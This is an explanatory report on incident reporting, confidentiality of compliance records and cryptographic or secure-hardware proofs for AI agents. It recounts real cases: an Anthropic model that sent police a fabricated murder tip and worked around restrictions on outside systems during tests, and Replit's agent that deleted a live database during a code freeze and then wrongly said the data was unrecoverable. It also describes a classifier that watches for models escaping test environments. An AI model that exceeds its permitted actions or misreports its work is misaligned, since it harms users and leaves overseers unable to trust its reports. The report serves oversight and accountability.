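Once the high-risk rules start in December 2027, the provider will have to report an incident as soon as it finds a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the harm, and within 15 days at most. Deployers will have to tell the provider immediately, and then the authority. Some incidents will be hard to notice. If a recruitment agent unlawfully ranked older applicants lower, no single rejection would reveal it, and the 15 days might not start until somebody compared thousands of rejections. Under Article 55, suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the AI Office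 without undue delay.

SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent deleting one company's customer records would normally fall far below that threshold. The law also exempts individual reports from the California Public Records Act, so the public can't request them.

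Under DORA, a bank whose payment agent sent thousands of payments to the wrong accounts might have to report the incident to its supervisor within a day. The bank is responsible for reporting, so it needs a contract that requires the agent's vendor to supply the facts quickly.

None of these rules would normally apply to the email agent that disclosed a home address. But under the EU's general data protection law, the company using the agent would have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about the disclosure, unless the disclosure was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk was high, the company would also have to tell the person whose address was disclosed.

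US federal policy is less clear. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that technology leaders signed an agreement in September 2026 to police themselves, and that President Trump called it "morally binding". Reports differ on what further step the White House then took in October. The headline of Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) describes a requirement for AI companies to report security incidents, while IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a directive to secure their systems.

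### Two incidents compared

During an internal test in July 2026, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. A year earlier, a coding agent sold by the software company Replit deleted the live production database of a paying customer, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr.

| Stage | False tip, 2026 | Deleted database, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 July | About 17 July |
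| Detection | Nobody noticed at the time | Lemkin noticed and questioned the agent |
| Internal finding | 28 September, in a review of old transcripts | 18 July, when Replit's chief executive saw Lemkin's posts |
| Notice to those affected | 7 October | None needed, since the customer knew first |
| Publication | 9 October, by Anthropic and the police | 18 July by Lemkin, and by 21 July by Replit |

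### The false tip

Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of these pages described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it remembered seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page did not describe a suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

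Anthropic could explain most of what happened because the transcript of the run contained the task, the instructions and the text of the tip. The company is less certain why it happened. It thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, but says further analysis may change its view of these cases. An outsider would need the full transcript to assess this explanation, and even then the model's written reasoning would be only a clue to why it acted as it did.

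The police could confirm from their own records that the tip was sent. After Anthropic contacted them, they found it marked as spam and never passed to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The records gave the time, 11:27 p.m., but the name and contact fields were empty, so the tip could have come from any anonymous member of the public. The police knew only from Anthropic that an AI model had written it, and what the test was for. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) shows that they were relaying the company's account when they described the test to the press. They also had only Anthropic's word that it discovered the tip on 28 September.

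The public learned less from Anthropic's report than the police did. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, some of them on websites run by federal, state and local agencies. In some cases Claude worked around restrictions on outside systems. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It said it had notified each agency involved and briefed the White House.

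Readers know about Philadelphia because the police issued their own statement, though they did not say which murder the tip concerned. Journalists supplied another missing detail. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department form. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

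Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". That appears to be true of the tip, but it was a spam filter and the police department's rules on human review that limited its impact. Police officials did not explain why the tip went to spam, so it is unclear how likely a similar tip would be to reach a detective.

### Where the two months went

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The full delay was 81 days. Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 days, then took another nine to tell the police.

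A stricter reporting deadline could therefore have removed only a small part of the delay. Anthropic would have met a 15-day limit starting on 28 September, and a 24-hour limit would have saved about eight days. The tip also doesn't appear to meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, since it caused no death or injury and involved no catastrophic risk. Anthropic seems to have told the police voluntarily.

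Faster detection would have helped much more. Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests, and Novaknown reports that the company left lower-risk tests like this one until last. That order was reasonable for finding the most dangerous behaviour first, but it delayed telling the police about a false statement in a murder case.

Live monitoring could shorten such delays. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The classifier might not have caught the tip, because the test was supposed to use real websites. Anthropic says that in its tests, newer tools blocked all the cases from its October report. It has also turned off live internet access for all its internal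 evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works reliably.

The last nine days of the delay are harder to explain. According to the police, Anthropic stopped the test on 28 September and told them about the finding on 7 October. Anthropic's report says it shared the finding on 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete". The two met that day, which may account for the difference in dates. Novaknown argues that if Anthropic knew enough to stop the test, it knew enough to warn the police. Anthropic may have wanted to confirm that the form had gone through, or to look for similar submissions, but it could have sent a short provisional warning while it did so.

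Companies that disclose incidents voluntarily may also do so much later, or only under pressure. Bot Mutiny cites a Verge report that Google's Gemini model entered the websites of three real companies during a security test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it in September. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed Anthropic's decision to disclose its incidents but said they showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

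### The deleted database

Lemkin had spent more than a week building an application with Replit's agent and was posting about it on X. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that deleted the live database. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked" and that the data could not be restored. He later found that restoring an earlier version worked, so a customer who had trusted the reply might have given up on recoverable data. The agent's claim that it "panicked" is also unreliable evidence of the cause, because the model generated it after the event.

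Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". He wrote that the company had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. He also offered Lemkin a refund and promised to investigate what had happened.

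The remedies suggest that an agent working on an unfinished application could reach the live data, and that the code freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation. Lemkin's screenshots could not establish this. Replit could check it against its own records, such as the agent's permissions, the commands it ran and the saved versions of the database. Lemkin could confirm that his data had disappeared and then returned. Other people had his screenshots and Masad's reply, which agreed on the main facts, but they could not examine the full run.

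None of the three rules in the table required anyone to report the incident to an authority. A coding agent is not normally high-risk under the AI Act, Replit was not a financial firm, and SB 53 had not yet become law. Data protection law might have applied if the records included people in Europe, because it treats accidental destruction of personal data as a breach, even if nobody else sees the data. Restoring the data would have reduced the risk and perhaps removed the need to notify anyone.

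The public heard about this incident within a day or so because the person harmed could see the damage, understood what had caused it and had a large audience. The Philadelphia police had none of the information they needed to recognise their own incident. A business that lost its data but had signed a confidentiality agreement with its vendor might also have said nothing in public.

### Reporting before the cause is known

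A company can often say within hours that its agent deleted a database or sent a false message. Finding out why takes longer because the developer may have to rerun the agent many times. Early explanations may be wrong or incomplete.

Anthropic's account of the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests changed over time. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that when the company disclosed the first three on 30 July 2026, it attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with a testing partner. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that identified two problems in the models' behaviour. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Someone who read only the first explanation might have concluded that fixing the connection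 would be enough.

Waiting until September to disclose anything would have produced a better first account, but the affected organisations and other AI companies running similar tests would have had six fewer weeks to check their own systems. Staged reporting avoids this choice because developers first report the facts needed for an immediate response and explain the cause later.

DORA has the clearest version of this approach. A firm's first notice gives basic facts about the incident, the update describes its effects and the state of the recovery, and the final report covers the root cause and the costs. Article 73 also lets a provider file an incomplete report first, but sets no deadline for the complete one. SB 53 allows but does not require a developer to amend its report if it learns more. Under Article 73 or SB 53, an authority may therefore have to press the company for an explanation.

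A vendor that repairs a dangerous agent immediately may destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Under Article 73, providers must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A vendor could cut off the agent's access to the database, then save a copy of the harness, instructions and logs before starting the repair.

Staged reports also have drawbacks. Authorities receive more paperwork, and people may keep citing early figures after the company has corrected them. Companies may fear that a provisional statement will count against them in court, and so write a first notice too vague to be useful. It would help if companies separated confirmed facts from suspicions in each report and named the records behind each statement.

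In its first notice about the email agent, the company might report that one message had disclosed a home address, that it had stopped the agent from sending email, and that it did not yet know how many other people were affected. An update a week later could give the number of similar emails, and a final report could explain whether the database query, the policy check or the approval screen caused the disclosure. If the company had kept traces for only one run in ten, it might have to count the affected people from the mail server's records, and it might never learn how most of the other addresses got into the emails.

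## How can compliance documents protect trade secrets and personal data?

If the company had kept every trace of its email agent, it could have identified everyone whose address the agent disclosed. It would also have held a second copy of those addresses, along with the agent's instructions and the patterns its policy check looks for. Publishing all of this would harm the customers and the vendor, but withholding all of it would leave outsiders unable to check the company's claims. The usual compromise is to give different readers different versions of the file.

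### What is sensitive, and who needs it

| Item | Harm if it became public | Who needs the original |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | Competitors could copy it, and attackers could look for ways around it | Developers, and auditors who test whether the agent follows it |
| Tool designs | Attackers would learn which systems the agent can reach and what requests they accept | Developers and the customer's security staff |
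| Model details, such as settings and extra training | Competitors could save themselves the development work | Developers, and auditors who compare the tested agent with the live one |
| Security controls | People could work out how to avoid them | Auditors and regulators; customers need to know what the controls miss |
| Test questions | Builders could tune the agent to pass, which would make later scores meaningless | Whoever runs or checks the test |
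| Customer data | Fraud, harassment or embarrassment for the customers | Whoever investigates a particular run |
| Supplier contracts | Rivals would learn prices, and the supplier could sue for breach of confidence | Lawyers and regulators; auditors need the clauses on logs and model changes |

Some controls need secrecy to work. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a chapter of the training course *Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection*, gives the example of a university's cheating detector, which students could evade if they knew how it worked. A vendor can choose to reveal its own instructions, but it can't waive its customers' privacy for them, because exposing their data harms people outside the company.

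Much of what companies call a trade secret may not legally be one. EU law sets three conditions: people in the field must not generally know the information or have ready access to it, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (2026), Margoni and King apply these conditions to the data used to train general-purpose models and conclude that a collection of public web pages would rarely qualify, though the method for choosing the pages might. By the same reasoning, the fact that an agent's emails need approval probably isn't a trade secret, but the exact patterns in its policy check could be.

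### One list of claims, four versions

The email agent's vendor and the company using it could prepare a public summary, a fuller file for customers and a complete file for regulators. Auditors could read sensitive material under supervision on the company's premises or computers, and take away notes but no copies.

The AI Act already has a similar arrangement for general-purpose models. Margoni and King describe three tiers of disclosure: to authorities, to companies that build on the model, and to the public. The information for companies includes the model's architecture, number of parameters and acceptable uses. Independent auditors have no tier of their own.

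Separate versions of a compliance document can become inconsistent, especially if the marketing department writes one and engineers write another. To prevent this, the company can keep one numbered list of claims and build every version from it. The list gives each claim's exact wording, the agent version and dates it covers, the evidence for it and the person responsible. If new evidence weakens a claim, the company has to correct every version that uses it.

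A shorter version can leave out detail, but nothing in the complete file should show it to be false or misleading. The list also has to describe the agent actually in use. The training chapter gives the example of a hospital whose documents omit a change of model. An authority relying on them might demand safeguards that no longer fit.

### A worked entry

Suppose the company claims that external emails containing customer data need human approval. This could mean that the agent is instructed to get approval, or that it can't send the email without it. Kaptein and colleagues use almost the same rule to explain the difference. Putting the rule in the prompt makes a violation less likely, but doesn't stop the email if the model ignores the instruction. The entry therefore has to name the control that blocks the email until a person approves it.

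With invented figures, it might read:

- **Claim 14:** External emails containing customer data need human approval.
- **Scope:** Version 4.2 of the agent, October 2026. "External" means any address outside the company, and "customer data" means anything from the customer database.
- **Control:** The harness holds every email that the policy check flags as containing customer data until a person releases it.
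- **Evidence:** The code that holds the email, approvals matched with the mail provider's list, and a hand check of 300 randomly chosen emails that the policy check did not flag.
- **Result:** Of 4,120 flagged emails, 4,117 had an approval. An administrator released the other three during an outage. Six of the 300 unflagged emails contained customer data.
- **Known limits:** The log does not show whether the approver saw the exact text.
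- **Responsible person:** The head of customer service.
- **Expiry:** The entry lapses if the model, the policy check or the mail system changes.

The claim is about all emails containing customer data, but the policy check misses some of them. A public summary saying that 99.9% of flagged emails had an approval would be true but would leave out the missed ones. If the agent sent 10,000 unflagged emails in October, the hand check suggests that about 200 contained customer data and went out without approval. The share of customer-data emails with approval would then be 4,117 out of about 4,320, or 95%. Because the hand check was small, the true number of missed emails could be from about 70 to 430.

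The four versions would present the entry as follows:

| Version | What it shows about claim 14 | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | The claim, its scope, the estimate of 95% with its uncertainty, and the fact that the company did the check itself | How the policy check works and which kinds of data it misses |
| Customer file | Also who can approve, how an administrator can override the hold, and that the check often misses home addresses | The exact patterns, and other customers' data |
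| Supervised inspection | Also the code, the patterns, the log entries and the 300 emails, with names hidden where the auditor does not need them | Supplier prices, and customer details unrelated to the test |
| Complete file | Everything, including the reason for each omission from the other versions | Nothing, though an authority may ask for only part of it |

An auditor would probably also want to know how many people approve emails. October averaged about 190 flagged emails per working day, which would take one person more than six hours a day at two minutes each. Kaptein and colleagues warn that agents can generate more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that someone could manipulate an agent into reaching the approval step through a series of harmless-looking actions.

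### The Auditability Card

For a shorter format, Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card with six questions about a system's records. The first five match their conditions for a verdict, and the sixth asks what happens when logs are missing. For the email agent, with the approval field added to its log, the card might look like this:

| Question | Answer for the email agent |
|---|---|
| What relevant actions does the system record? | Database queries and sent emails, but not blocked attempts |
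| Which phases of a run does the record cover? | Lookup and sending, with the approver's name and the time of approval |
| Which policies can software check from the record? | Four of the company's six email rules; not the rules on exact text and retries |
| What chain of responsibility is available? | The email agent and the approver, but not whoever gave the agent the task |
| What protects the record from changes? | A hash chain, with the latest fingerprint sent to an outside service every hour |
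| What happens if logs are missing? | The mail provider can confirm sent messages, but nothing can recover blocked drafts |

The vendor could publish this card without revealing a prompt, a detection pattern or a customer's name. Before signing a contract, a buyer could learn from it that the log can't be used to settle a dispute about what the approver saw. Nian and colleagues also filled in a partial card for Aegis, which checks tool calls before they run, and acknowledge in the card that Aegis has no built-in way to recover from missing logs.

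One proposal is for agent frameworks to generate part of the card automatically from their settings, which would make exaggeration harder. The rest would depend on the vendor's honesty. The card describes only the quality of the records, so an agent that often discloses private data could still have an excellent card. It also has no questions about how long the company keeps logs or who can read them, and a company that handles personal data should probably add both questions.

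### What confidentiality law protects

Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect the trade secrets and source code they obtain. They may request only data strictly necessary for their work, and they must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the July 2026 amendment left this article unchanged.

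Article 78 governs what authorities do with information they have received, so a vendor can't rely on it to refuse to hand over a document the law requires. It also has exceptions, taken from EU trade secrets law, that cover whistleblowing and some other disclosures in the public interest.

The amendment added rules for cases in which the AI Office supervises an agent directly. A company facing a decision can see the AI Office's file under terms negotiated to protect other companies' business secrets. The AI Office sets the terms if the parties can't agree, and it may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. A tool supplier whose documents are in the file therefore can't be certain that they will stay confidential.

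Most of this would not help the vendor of an ordinary email agent, because such an agent is probably not high-risk. If a data protection authority demanded the agent's logs, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply instead. It requires the authority's staff to keep professional secrecy, even after they leave the job.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows developers of frontier models to redact the safety documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify any redaction in the published version, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

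Under SB 53, the developer decides which redactions are necessary, and its description of them can be vague if a fuller one would reveal the secret. The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to read the unredacted original. When officials pass incident reports to other parts of government, they must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets, but the law doesn't forbid them to share the reports. The redaction rules don't apply to the email agent's vendor, though it could adopt them voluntarily.

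### When a person asks for an explanation

Trade secrets can also conflict with the rights of the person an automated decision affects. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered such a conflict in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused CK, a woman in Austria, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment, and the firm replied that a trade secret protected it from having to say more.

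An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the values the firm had assigned to her and the ranges behind those values. To let her check the answer, the expert also wanted the firm to list scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. That would have revealed much of the firm's method, and possibly other people's data.

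The Court of Justice held instead that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

If a company believes that the required information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling also prevents EU countries from denying access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law had done.

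Suppose the recruitment agent rejects an applicant without any human involvement. The employer could explain, without revealing the system prompt, that the applicant would have reached the shortlist with two more years of experience. But because an agent's output varies, the employer should first run the changed application several times. If the applicant made the shortlist in only six of ten runs, the explanation would overstate the applicant's chances.

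The right covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In an earlier case, the court held that a credit score can count as such a decision if another company relies on it heavily. The AI Act adds a narrower right to ask the deployer of a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither right would normally apply to someone who received a badly written email, though that person could ask for a copy of their own personal data.

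The ruling does not say how authorities should weigh the interests, so they could reach different results in similar cases. The case concerned data protection law, but Margoni and King argue by analogy that the same approach should apply to secrecy claims under the AI Act.

### Protecting the data in the logs

Any developer, auditor or intruder who opened a detailed log of the email agent could disclose the home address again. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with data minimisation, the EU legal principle that organisations should hold no more personal data than they need. Several measures reduce the risk of disclosure, but each can also remove evidence.

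**Minimisation.** The harness could record that an email contained "contact details" without storing the details. An auditor could then see which emails needed approval, provided the labels are right. If the policy check that missed the home address also writes the label, the log will describe that email as containing no customer data. Software that redacts logs automatically may also miss the address and leave it in the text. An auditor therefore needs some unredacted emails to test the labels against, as in the hand check of 300.

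The log could replace the customer's name with a pseudonym, such as C-4821, and keep the list of names elsewhere. An auditor could still follow one customer through many runs. But to compare the log with the mail provider's records, which identify customers by email address, the auditor would have to rely on someone with the list to match the two. Pseudonyms also give little protection in free text, since a sentence about a delivery to a particular house may identify the customer anyway. As long as the company can link the code to a person, EU law still treats its log as personal data.

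**Separate storage of text and fingerprints.** The company could keep the emails in a restricted store and put only their fingerprints in the main log. An auditor could then fill the gap in claim 14 by comparing the fingerprints of the approved text and the sent text, without reading the email. A mismatch would be harder to interpret than a match, because even a footer added by the mail server would change the fingerprint. The auditor also couldn't tell from the fingerprints whether the email contained an address.

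Someone can recover short, predictable text from its fingerprint by guessing. If a country has 30 million home addresses, an ordinary computer could calculate all their fingerprints within about a minute and find the address whose fingerprint matches the one in the log. To prevent this, the harness can add a long random value to the text before calculating the fingerprint, and keep that value in the restricted store.

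The restricted store can record who opened which email, when and why. This discourages browsing and helps the company trace a leak. The record works only if each person has their own account, but at least one team leader's password may be widely known. Tight restrictions can weaken an audit, because if only two employees may open the store, the auditor sees only what they retrieve.

The company could delete the text of emails after 90 days and keep the times, approvals and fingerprints for longer. If the hash chain covers only the fingerprints, auditors can still verify it after the text is deleted. If a customer complained on day 100, they could supply the email they had received, and an auditor could check that its fingerprint matched the log. The auditor would need the random value used to compute the fingerprint. Deleting that value would give the customer more privacy, but nobody could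 then check a copy of the email against the log.

Routine deletion can look like concealment to an outsider, so the log should record what the company deleted, when and under which rule. If someone complains, the company should pause deletion for the runs involved. EU law allows companies to refuse an erasure request when they need the data for a legal claim. Without that exception, a customer who asked the company to erase everything could destroy the evidence for their own complaint.

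A reasonable arrangement for the email agent would be to keep approvals and fingerprints for all emails, the full text for a short period, and a small random sample of full text for longer under strict access rules. The sample would preserve some evidence of how often the policy check fails, but it would not help a customer who had lost their own copy of an email outside the sample.

### Do secrecy claims hide weak controls?

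Suppose the vendor redacts the description of its policy check, citing security. The hidden paragraph might list patterns that an attacker could exploit, show that the check never looks for home addresses, or both. A reader of the redacted version can't tell whether the vendor is protecting its customers from attackers or hiding a flaw to protect its reputation.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* shows that the suspicion can be justified. The information the firm gave CK indicated that her credit was very good, yet the phone company had turned her down because of the firm's assessment. The Vienna court saw clear indications that the information she received was incorrect. CK could not find out the reason for the contradiction without access to the information the firm withheld.

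An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can obstruct the AI Act's transparency duties by claiming that a system's basic functions are proprietary. According to Margoni and King, courts in several EU countries have routinely rejected claims that "all company information" is secret. These sources show that companies make excessive claims, but they don't measure how often, and many redactions are probably legitimate. Companies can also hide a weak control by disclosing too much. The training chapter warns against burying information in long documents, which wastes the authority's time.

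Giving a reason for each redaction makes excessive secrecy claims easier to spot. A reader learns almost nothing from the label "Confidential". A better note would state that the vendor removed two paragraphs listing the patterns the policy check detects, because publishing them would help people evade it, and that the check's error rate appears under claim 14. In a public procurement case that Margoni and King discuss, the Court of Justice required authorities to make companies substantiate their secrecy claims. Even if the information was secret, the authorities had to disclose its essential content in a neutral form as far as possible.

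If a company keeps the unredacted original, someone can later check its reason for a redaction. SB 53's five-year retention period would outlast most disputes about an email, but the company could alter the original in that time. If it deposited a cryptographic hash of the unredacted file with an outside party on the day of publication, any later change could be detected by comparing the file with the hash.

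Someone independent also has to read the full text. Margoni and King want the company to prove that each secret meets the legal definition of a trade secret, and an authority to give a reasoned decision that a court can review. An auditor could play a smaller role by stating whether any redaction changes the conclusion a reader would draw, as METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to do. For claim 14, the auditor would object to removing the hand check, because the public would then see only the 99.9% figure.

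Checking redactions takes time and expertise. Margoni and King worry that authorities' limited capacity could become a bottleneck, and a small vendor may not be able to pay for an auditor. It makes sense to check redactions that affect a claim about safety or personal data first and supplier prices last.

An independent reader can find only what is in the file. If the company had never checked the 300 unflagged emails, the complete file would also show 99.9%, and the reader would have no redaction to question.

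## Can cryptography or secure hardware prove compliance without disclosure?

An independent reviewer has to read the original to check a redacted file, and the company has to trust that reviewer with its secrets. Cryptography and secure hardware can replace some of this reading by letting a company prove certain claims about its agent while keeping the evidence private.

### Fixing a secret in advance

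A commitment fixes a secret value so that its owner can't change it later. Suppose the vendor of the email agent adds a long random value to the code of its policy check, calculates the fingerprint of the two together and gives that fingerprint to an auditor on 1 October. If a dispute arises in December, the vendor can hand over the code and the random value, and the auditor can repeat the calculation to check that the fingerprint matches. A good commitment is binding, meaning the vendor can't find different code with the same fingerprint, and hiding, meaning the auditor can't work out the code from the fingerprint.

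The auditor has to trust the hash function, but doesn't have to take the vendor's word for what the code was in October. But until the vendor reveals the code, the auditor can't judge its quality, and the vendor could have committed to a policy check that lets every email through.

### Proving a statement about the secret

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, give the example of a benefit for people who earn less than $30,000. An applicant can prove that they qualify without revealing their income. Formally, the applicant proves that they know a secret w for which

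C(x, w) = y

Here C is the rule written as a calculation, x is the public input ($30,000), w is the applicant's income and y is the public result ("eligible"). The agency receives x, y and the proof.

The proof shows only that the applicant knows some number below 30,000. Someone who earns $50,000 could enter $20,000. To prevent this, the tax office could sign each person's income, and C could also check the signature. The agency would then have to trust the tax office, but not the applicant. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) refers to a "source-integrity gap" in such proofs.

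To make a proof, software rewrites C as a long list of additions and multiplications of whole numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. It encodes the intermediate results in polynomials, commits to them, and shows that the required equations hold at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if each point is chosen at random from p possibilities, a false equation passes one check with probability at most d/p. If d is one million and p is 2¹²⁴, that probability is less than 1 in 10³¹. The random points usually come from a hash of the prover's commitments, so the proof is a file that anyone can check later without contacting the prover.

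Some proof systems also need a one-time setup that uses secret numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs, so the setup should take place in public.

### Why large neural networks are expensive to prove

A proof has to cover every step of the calculation, and a large language model performs an enormous number of steps. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves which text a model produced. For a 16,384-token text and a 32-billion-parameter model, the prover has to commit to about 600 billion values and look up about 700 billion more in tables.

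The tables are necessary because neural networks also use functions that additions and multiplications can't express directly, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. For these functions, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table of correct pairs.

Working with remainders can also make a false equation look true. For example, 3 × 5 = 1 appears true when comparing remainders after division by 7, because 15 leaves a remainder of 1. Sable therefore has to keep every number small enough to prevent this.

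Language models also normally use floating-point numbers, and how these are rounded can change with the software or the other requests on the server. Proof systems usually replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Solberg's version of one model agreed with the original on the most likely token at only 86.3% of positions in a test text. Solberg's versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. A company that relies on such a proof has to serve the whole-number version to its customers, or the proof will be about a different model from the one they use.

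### How secure hardware attests to a result

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to test a model without showing the model to the auditor or the test questions to the model's owner:

1. The protected machine loads a public software image and creates a fresh pair of encryption keys.
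2. A security chip measures the machine by calculating fingerprints of its basic software and the image.
3. The chip signs the measurements and the new public key with a key that nobody can extract. This signed statement is called a remote attestation.
4. The owner and the auditor check the signature and compare the measurements with the image they approved. The owner then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
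5. The machine runs the test in a sandbox and publishes one overall score, with an attestation that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test.

A customer could later use the model in a similar environment and receive an attestation with each reply showing that it came from the tested model. This would help match a tested agent to the one in use. The verifier has to trust the hardware maker and whoever reviewed the public image, but not the company that owns the model.

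The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary Amazon processors, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected graphics processor (GPU). At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. Most of the increase came from using ordinary processors instead of a GPU, since the protection itself only about doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable GPUs to cost as little as five times the normal price.

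The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed one scored 58.9%. An attestation can show that the compressed model was derived from the uncompressed one, but not that the two behave alike.

### Proving a random sample

If proving every request takes too much computation, a company can prove a random sample. It first links all its requests in a hash chain and gives the auditor the final hash. The auditor then chooses which requests the company must prove. The choice must come after the company hands over the hash, because a company that knew the choice in advance could run the proper model on those requests alone. The chance of catching a violation follows the same formula as for a sample of traces.

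A proof can also cover a random sample of the computation behind one reply. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly chosen layers of a model and reports a single run on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proves random pieces of the computation while the company serves its normal floating-point model.

In Song's design, no auditor is present to choose the sample, so the company derives it from a hash. The company can therefore change a trivial detail and draw again until it gets a sample it likes. If half the computation is bad, the probability that k random samples all miss the problem is 2⁻ᵏ. Keeping the total chance of cheating below 2⁻⁴⁰ over 2⁶⁴ attempts takes about 104 samples. The design uses 105 in each of three groups, or 315 in all. With an outside source of randomness and less demanding targets, 153 are enough.

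At these settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% would take 2,073 samples and cost about 6.6 times as much. Song responds that the most common ways of saving money, such as sending a request to a smaller model, affect almost all the computation.

### Comparing the methods

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, tested full proofs on small models, using one desktop computer:

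- A credit-style formula with 110 parameters took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to prove, depending on the proof system. Computing it without a proof took less than five millionths of a second.
- A small neural network for credit risk, with 7,800 parameters, took about 0.7 seconds.
- Five versions of an image classifier, with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters, each took about 7.8 seconds. The times barely differ because the software padded all five calculations to the same length.

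The software that managed the audit took 29% to 38% of the total time on the two smallest models and much less on the larger ones.

The researchers then compared full proofs with three alternatives. One is multi-party computation, in which several parties each hold a random-looking share of the model and the input. They compute the result together, and none sees the whole. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that communication between the parties accounts for much of the overhead.

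| Method | What goes in | What the verifier receives | Whom the verifier must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof | A committed model and a private input | The result and a proof of 21 to 33 KB | Nobody, apart from those who ran any setup | About 83,000 to 126,000 times plain computation |
| Secure hardware | An encrypted model and input | The result and a signed attestation | The hardware maker | 1.05 to 2.13 times |
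| Multi-party computation | Shares of the model and input | The result of a joint computation | The parties, not to collude | 30 seconds for one image classifier, with gigabytes of traffic |
| Sampled proofs | Every request, linked in a hash chain | Proofs for the chosen requests | Whoever supplies the randomness | About 317 times, at one request in 1,000 |

Scaramuzza and colleagues measured only the full and sampled proofs. They took the other figures from earlier work on larger image models and different machines, so the table can't rank the methods precisely.

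The paper describes the reduction from proving only one request in 1,000 as four orders of magnitude, but its figures of 594 and 1.49 milliseconds differ by a factor of about 400. Each test stream had only 300 requests, so at that rate most streams would contain no proof. This probably explains why the small credit network appeared to run faster with sampled proofs than without any.

The paper's conclusion still seems reasonable. Full proofs suit an auditor who wants to check a few decisions, possibly months later. Sampling suits a constant stream of requests, and secure hardware suits cases where everyone trusts the hardware maker.

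### The largest language models with proofs

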